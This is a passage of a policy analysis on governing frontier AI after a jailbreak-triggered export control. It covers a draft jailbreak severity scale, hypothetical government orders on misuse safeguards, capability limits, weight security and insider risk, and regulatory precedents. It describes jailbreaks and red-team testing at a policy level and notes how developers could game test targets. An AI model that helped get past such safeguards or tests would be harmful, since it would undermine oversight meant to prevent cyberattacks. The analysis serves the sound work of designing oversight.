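The members asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply, though officials have answered a few of the questions elsewhere, including at the House hearing in July. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that the company's reaction to the government's concerns led to the controls. If so, officials raised their concerns before the order, but the claim doesn't establish how much they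 explained. The questions about what would end the restriction became moot when Lutnick lifted it, though another developer would still want the answers.

### A severity score for jailbreaks

An official can't set a threshold for safeguards without a way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. In July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, written with feedback from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

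Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures. The table applies them to two invented cases. In the minor case, someone posts a prompt on social media that gets a model to find a common website flaw. In the serious case, a prompt on a public forum gets a model to write working exploits for almost any software, including exploits for flaws that no other model can find.

| Measure | What it covers | Minor case | Grave case |
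|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0, because free scanners find the same flaw | 4, because it speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack the technique works on | Not scored | Top score |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models an attack takes | Not scored | Top score, because it works first time |
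| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Not scored | Top score, because it is public |
| Result | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The minor jailbreak is public and easy to use, but scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but today it would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

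Amazon's finding would also score at or near zero if Anthropic is right that several weaker models could do the same tasks. A low score would not have reassured officials who feared a worse jailbreak, because the scale rates a jailbreak that has been found, not the chance that someone will find a worse one.

For any jailbreak with some capability gain, assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. Adding the scores can rank a jailbreak that barely helps attackers above one that gives them a dangerous new ability. If every measure runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a technique that barely helps attackers but works on everything, is easy to use and is public gets 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A technique that gives experts a dangerous new ability, but works against only one type of target, takes great skill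 and is known only to a trusted researcher, might get 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. A foreign intelligence service would much rather have the second technique. Assessors can raise its level to correct for this, but they cannot lower the level of the first.

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed four measures in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Three roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth is "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth is a useful addition because an attacker can do much more with an agent than with one answer. Hayum notes that the UK's AI Security Institute got a jailbreak of Fable 5 working for single exchanges within hours, but took days to extend it to agent tasks. He also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each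 reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has since taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November it proposed a rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are very close to the measures in the July draft.

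Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that CVSS worked well as a common language but badly for deciding what to fix. The score does not show whether attackers are using the flaw or whether the affected machine matters. The US civilian cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on these scores. Jailbreak scores have a similar gap, since the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls live systems than against a customer service chatbot. The newsletter's writer has an interest in the outcome because he helped found another scoring project, but the problems he describes with CVSS are real.

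A more basic criticism is that developers would be grading themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the draft scale but point out that developers gain by understating a jailbreak's severity, because they like to boast about how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their scoring rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. In the longer term, they want grading done by an outside clearinghouse, similar to the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

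The industry seems to be moving the other way. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to have their own standards body, free of government oversight, by early 2027. Microsoft helped with the July draft, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (Microsoft, 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Developers can reasonably grade jailbreaks of their own models when deciding which to fix first, but somebody else should assign the grade if a government order depends on it.

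### Four orders for June

The orders below are hypothetical, and most of their numbers are invented. They illustrate what Lutnick could have sent on 12 June, depending on what he wanted. Export law gave Commerce no obvious power to order a product redesign, so he might have had to present them as conditions for lifting the licence requirement.

The likeliest aim was a better misuse safeguard:

> *This example order concerns misuse safeguards.* We fear that members of the public will bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and get help with cyberattacks that they could not get from other widely available models. This order covers every public version of Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. From tonight, send all requests to look for security flaws to Claude Opus 4.8. By 26 June, block the technique in the attached report. CAISI will then make 300 attempts using that technique and CAISI's own variations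 on it, and give five experienced testers 40 hours each to find other jailbreaks. An attempt succeeds if Fable 5 answers the request instead of passing it to Opus 4.8. The order ends if all 300 attempts fail and CAISI rates none of the testers' findings CJS-3 or higher. If CAISI has not reported by 10 July, the order lapses.

Anthropic could have started work on this demand the same evening, and most customers would have kept the model. But the threshold is stricter than it looks, because a classifier that blocks 99.5% of attempts would still fail about 78% of the time by letting at least one of the 300 through. If officials think 99.5% is good enough, they should require more attempts and allow a few to succeed.

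They could also set the threshold in money. FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave runs, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. A dollar threshold would let officials hold every developer to the same standard, which the members of Congress had asked about, but it would need regular updating because automation makes attacks cheaper. FAR.AI also tests models for several developers before release, so a government that relied on it to judge whether models meet the threshold should ask who pays for the work.

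If officials also distrusted some of the organisations using Mythos 5, they needed to issue a separate order that named those organisations, suspended their access and specified the evidence required to restore it. The repair of Fable 5 and the vetting of Mythos 5 users could then have gone ahead without either delaying the other.

A demand for a less capable model would look very different:

> *Illustration: capability limit.* We fear that anyone who obtains the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and removes its safeguards could use it to build working attacks. This order covers both products and any model derived from the same weights. You must tell us within ten working days whether you will retrain the model or withdraw it. CAISI will train any replacement further on 100 million tokens of exploit code, then test it with its safeguards off. The replacement passes if it builds no more working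 exploits for the Firefox browser than Claude Opus 4.8 does after the same training. Until a replacement passes, only organisations already approved for Mythos 5 may use the current model. The order ends when a replacement passes and you have deleted the old weights, or when a model that anyone can download matches Mythos 5 on this test.

This order leaves out finding flaws because that is too close to ordinary programming. Opus 4.8 is a sensible comparison because it had no deliberate cyber training and was far worse than Mythos 5 at Firefox exploits. Officials could also borrow cyber thresholds from developers' safety frameworks, but Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these thresholds trigger extra safeguards and do not require a less capable model.

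The requirement to delete the old weights is harsh, but without it a thief could still steal the more dangerous model. An official who wants defenders to keep that model has to accept an incomplete capability limit and protect the remaining copy with a weight-security order. The last clause might have ended the order before a retrained model was ready, because Anthropic put the free Chinese model GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos in September. An official who expected that in June might reasonably have decided against a capability limit.

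If the worry was theft, both models could have stayed on sale:

> *Illustration: weight security.* We fear that an organised criminal group will copy the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This order covers every machine that holds them, including your cloud partners' machines. Add no new storage sites from today. By 31 August, limit outgoing data so that sending out a complete copy would take at least ten days, even using every route at once, and be able to detect and stop a theft within one day. A penetration team that we both approve will then spend four weeks trying to take a dummy file of the same size, starting from an ordinary employee's account. The order ends if the team takes no more than a tenth of the file. By 31 August, also give us a dated plan for resisting foreign intelligence services.

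The danger Lutnick cited was foreign military intelligence, but it appears here only in the last sentence. Anthropic has conceded that no frontier developer can reliably keep state hackers out, so an exit condition that required doing so would keep the order in place for years. Asking for a dated plan is more honest. Anthropic could start the plan from the example safety and security framework that METR (2025) has put in the public domain, which has gaps for a developer to fill in.

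The last order concerns people whom Anthropic trusts:

> An illustrative order on insider risk could read: "We fear that one person with authorised access could copy the weights, switch off a classifier or let outsiders use Mythos 5. This order covers all staff and contractors, whatever their nationality. From today, nobody may copy the weights without a second person's approval. By 12 July, the developer must apply the same rule to the other two actions and remove access from everyone whose job does not require it. An auditor will then make 20 improper requests over a month without warning staff. The order ends when the auditor has checked the access list and staff have refused all 20 requests."

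Twenty refusals are fairly weak evidence. Staff who approved one improper request in seven would have about a 5% chance of refusing 20 in a row. An auditor would need about 60 refusals in a row to be roughly 95% confident that staff approve fewer than 5% of improper requests, but someone would probably notice the auditor before then.

If officials were worried specifically about foreign staff, they could have used the ordinary licensing process for individuals. Just Security explains that each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and that the government can attach safeguards to its approval. The process is slow, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives, but the rest of the team can continue. The article also argues that the government should publish a general framework for this access, so that developers do not have to infer the rules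 from letters to one company.

### Clinical holds and the Italian ban on ChatGPT

Other regulators already write orders with stated exit conditions. Under section 312.42 of its rules, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a clinical hold on a drug trial, which stops the company from starting or continuing it. The rule lists the possible grounds, such as an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants. Unless participants face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must first try to resolve the problem with the company.

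The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, but it must identify the studies and briefly explain the reason. It sends a written explanation within 30 days. The company can resume the studies once it corrects the cited deficiencies or otherwise satisfies the agency. The FDA has 30 days to answer a complete written response and must give reasons if it keeps the hold in place.

An official can therefore act within minutes and still say what is wrong. However, "otherwise satisfies" leaves the FDA some discretion, and 30 days is longer than the entire June episode, so the rule is less generous than it first looks. The FDA also has decades of experience judging whether a trial is dangerous, and nobody yet has comparable experience with frontier models.

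Governments could borrow this procedure without adopting drug-style approval for AI. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must. A hold would burden developers much less than having to prove safety every time, because the regulator has to give a reason for stopping something.

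Italy provides a precedent in AI. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Less than two weeks later the Garante published a list of conditions. By 30 April OpenAI had to publish a clearer privacy notice, change its legal basis for using people's data in training, let people object to that use or have their data corrected or erased, and ask users to confirm their age. The Garante set later dates for a publicity campaign and a proper age-verification system. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April.

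The list worked because it specified what OpenAI had to build, and because the Garante could check much of it by opening the website. Jailbreak resistance is much harder to check. After OpenAI met the conditions, the Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 fined the company €15 million, partly over the legal basis for its training data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. An exit condition should therefore specify what it ends, because a developer that is allowed to offer its product again may still face a penalty for what happened before.

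### What a developer can do

A developer that receives a vague demand can restate it in writing within hours instead of waiting for a clearer one, saying which danger it thinks officials mean, what it will do and by when. On 12 June Anthropic might have written: "We understand your concern to be the technique in Amazon's report, not theft of the weights or the conduct of our staff. Tonight we will start routing all requests to find security flaws to a weaker model. Please tell us by noon tomorrow if this does not address your concern."

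An official can easily correct a specific mistake, and the letter creates a record of who knew what, though the company could still face penalties if the government doesn't reply. The letter could also help build trust, which both sides were short of in June. A company that argues over whether a jailbreak matters may look reckless to officials, even if it is right, but it looks much less reckless if it takes a temporary precaution while it argues.

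The developer should then propose a test and state which result would lead it to take the model down. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models would have been more persuasive if CAISI had chosen harder tasks and both sides had agreed beforehand what would count as failure. Offering only a test the product is certain to pass is worse than offering none, because officials will notice.

The best time to agree on a response is before anyone finds the jailbreak. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that evaluation protocols "cannot be spun up at the eleventh hour". They also worry that if governments react only to what they happen to hear about, executives will think twice before reporting a danger. Anthropic has promised to begin emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to staff its main reporting channels around the clock. CNAS adds a range of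 government responses, from requiring a patch to restricting access to verified users or cutting off the public. A joint plan might combine them like this, again with invented time limits:

| Rating | What the developer does | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 or CJS-1 | Fixes it in a routine update | Nothing |
| CJS-2 | Reports it within three days and fixes it within a month | Tests the fix |
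| CJS-3 | Reports it within a day and sends affected requests to a weaker model | Tests the fix within a week |
| CJS-4 | Starts emergency measures at once | May suspend public access, with written reasons and an exit condition |

Under this plan, Amazon's finding would probably have led to a routine update. Officials who disagreed could have challenged the rating, which is a narrower and more technical argument than whether Fable 5 was safe. The plan should also name a contact on each side, because it is better to work out who can talk to whom before an emergency. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick addressed his 30 June letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, and not to Dario Amodei, whom the administration had criticised.

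### Gaming, ageing and secrecy

Precise targets encourage gaming. A developer may block only the attacks it knows CAISI will try, or argue that a CJS-3 jailbreak is really CJS-2. The safeguards order above reduces both problems by having CAISI assign the rating and choose its own variations after Anthropic has finished the repair. The gaming that remains is tolerable if a company still has to do most of the useful work to meet the target, as it would to stop a penetration team from taking a dummy file. Gaming is less tolerable in a capability test, because a model might score badly on one browser and still be good at attacking others. CAISI should therefore keep some of its test targets secret.

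Targets also become outdated. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) points out that a fixed threshold can hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that a threshold based on added risk may loosen gradually through "risk creep". The forum regards the choice between them as open.

An order to one company can avoid much of this difficulty if it lasts only a short time, because a threshold set on 12 June will still make sense on 10 July. For an order that might last longer, officials can keep a fixed threshold and add an expiry date, after which they have to justify it again. They can also specify an event that ends it early, such as the release of an equally capable model that anyone can download. This doesn't solve the problem for permanent laws, but none of the demands that caused trouble in 2026 were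 of that kind.

The objection about secrecy is the most serious, because some demands rest on intelligence. Officials could address it by splitting the order in two. A public or confidential part would state the kind of safety, the models covered, the deadline and the exit condition. A classified annex would contain the evidence, any details of the attack that would help others repeat it, and the names of suspected groups. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick had already offered to discuss such material in a classified meeting.

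Only people with a security clearance could read a classified annex. That would exclude most of Anthropic's engineers and presumably all of its foreign ones, including some of the people who would build the fix. The unclassified part of the demand therefore has to be detailed enough for them to work from. "Block requests like these 50 examples" would suffice, even if the engineers never learn who sent the originals.

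In an order to change a product, a secret threshold is much harder to defend than secret test questions. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but a company that doesn't know the threshold won't know how much work to do. Officials may still want to put the threshold in the annex, since they already keep the cyber threshold under the June executive order secret. If they can't make it public, they should at least tell a cleared executive at the company and let an independent official with the same clearance confirm when the company has reached it.
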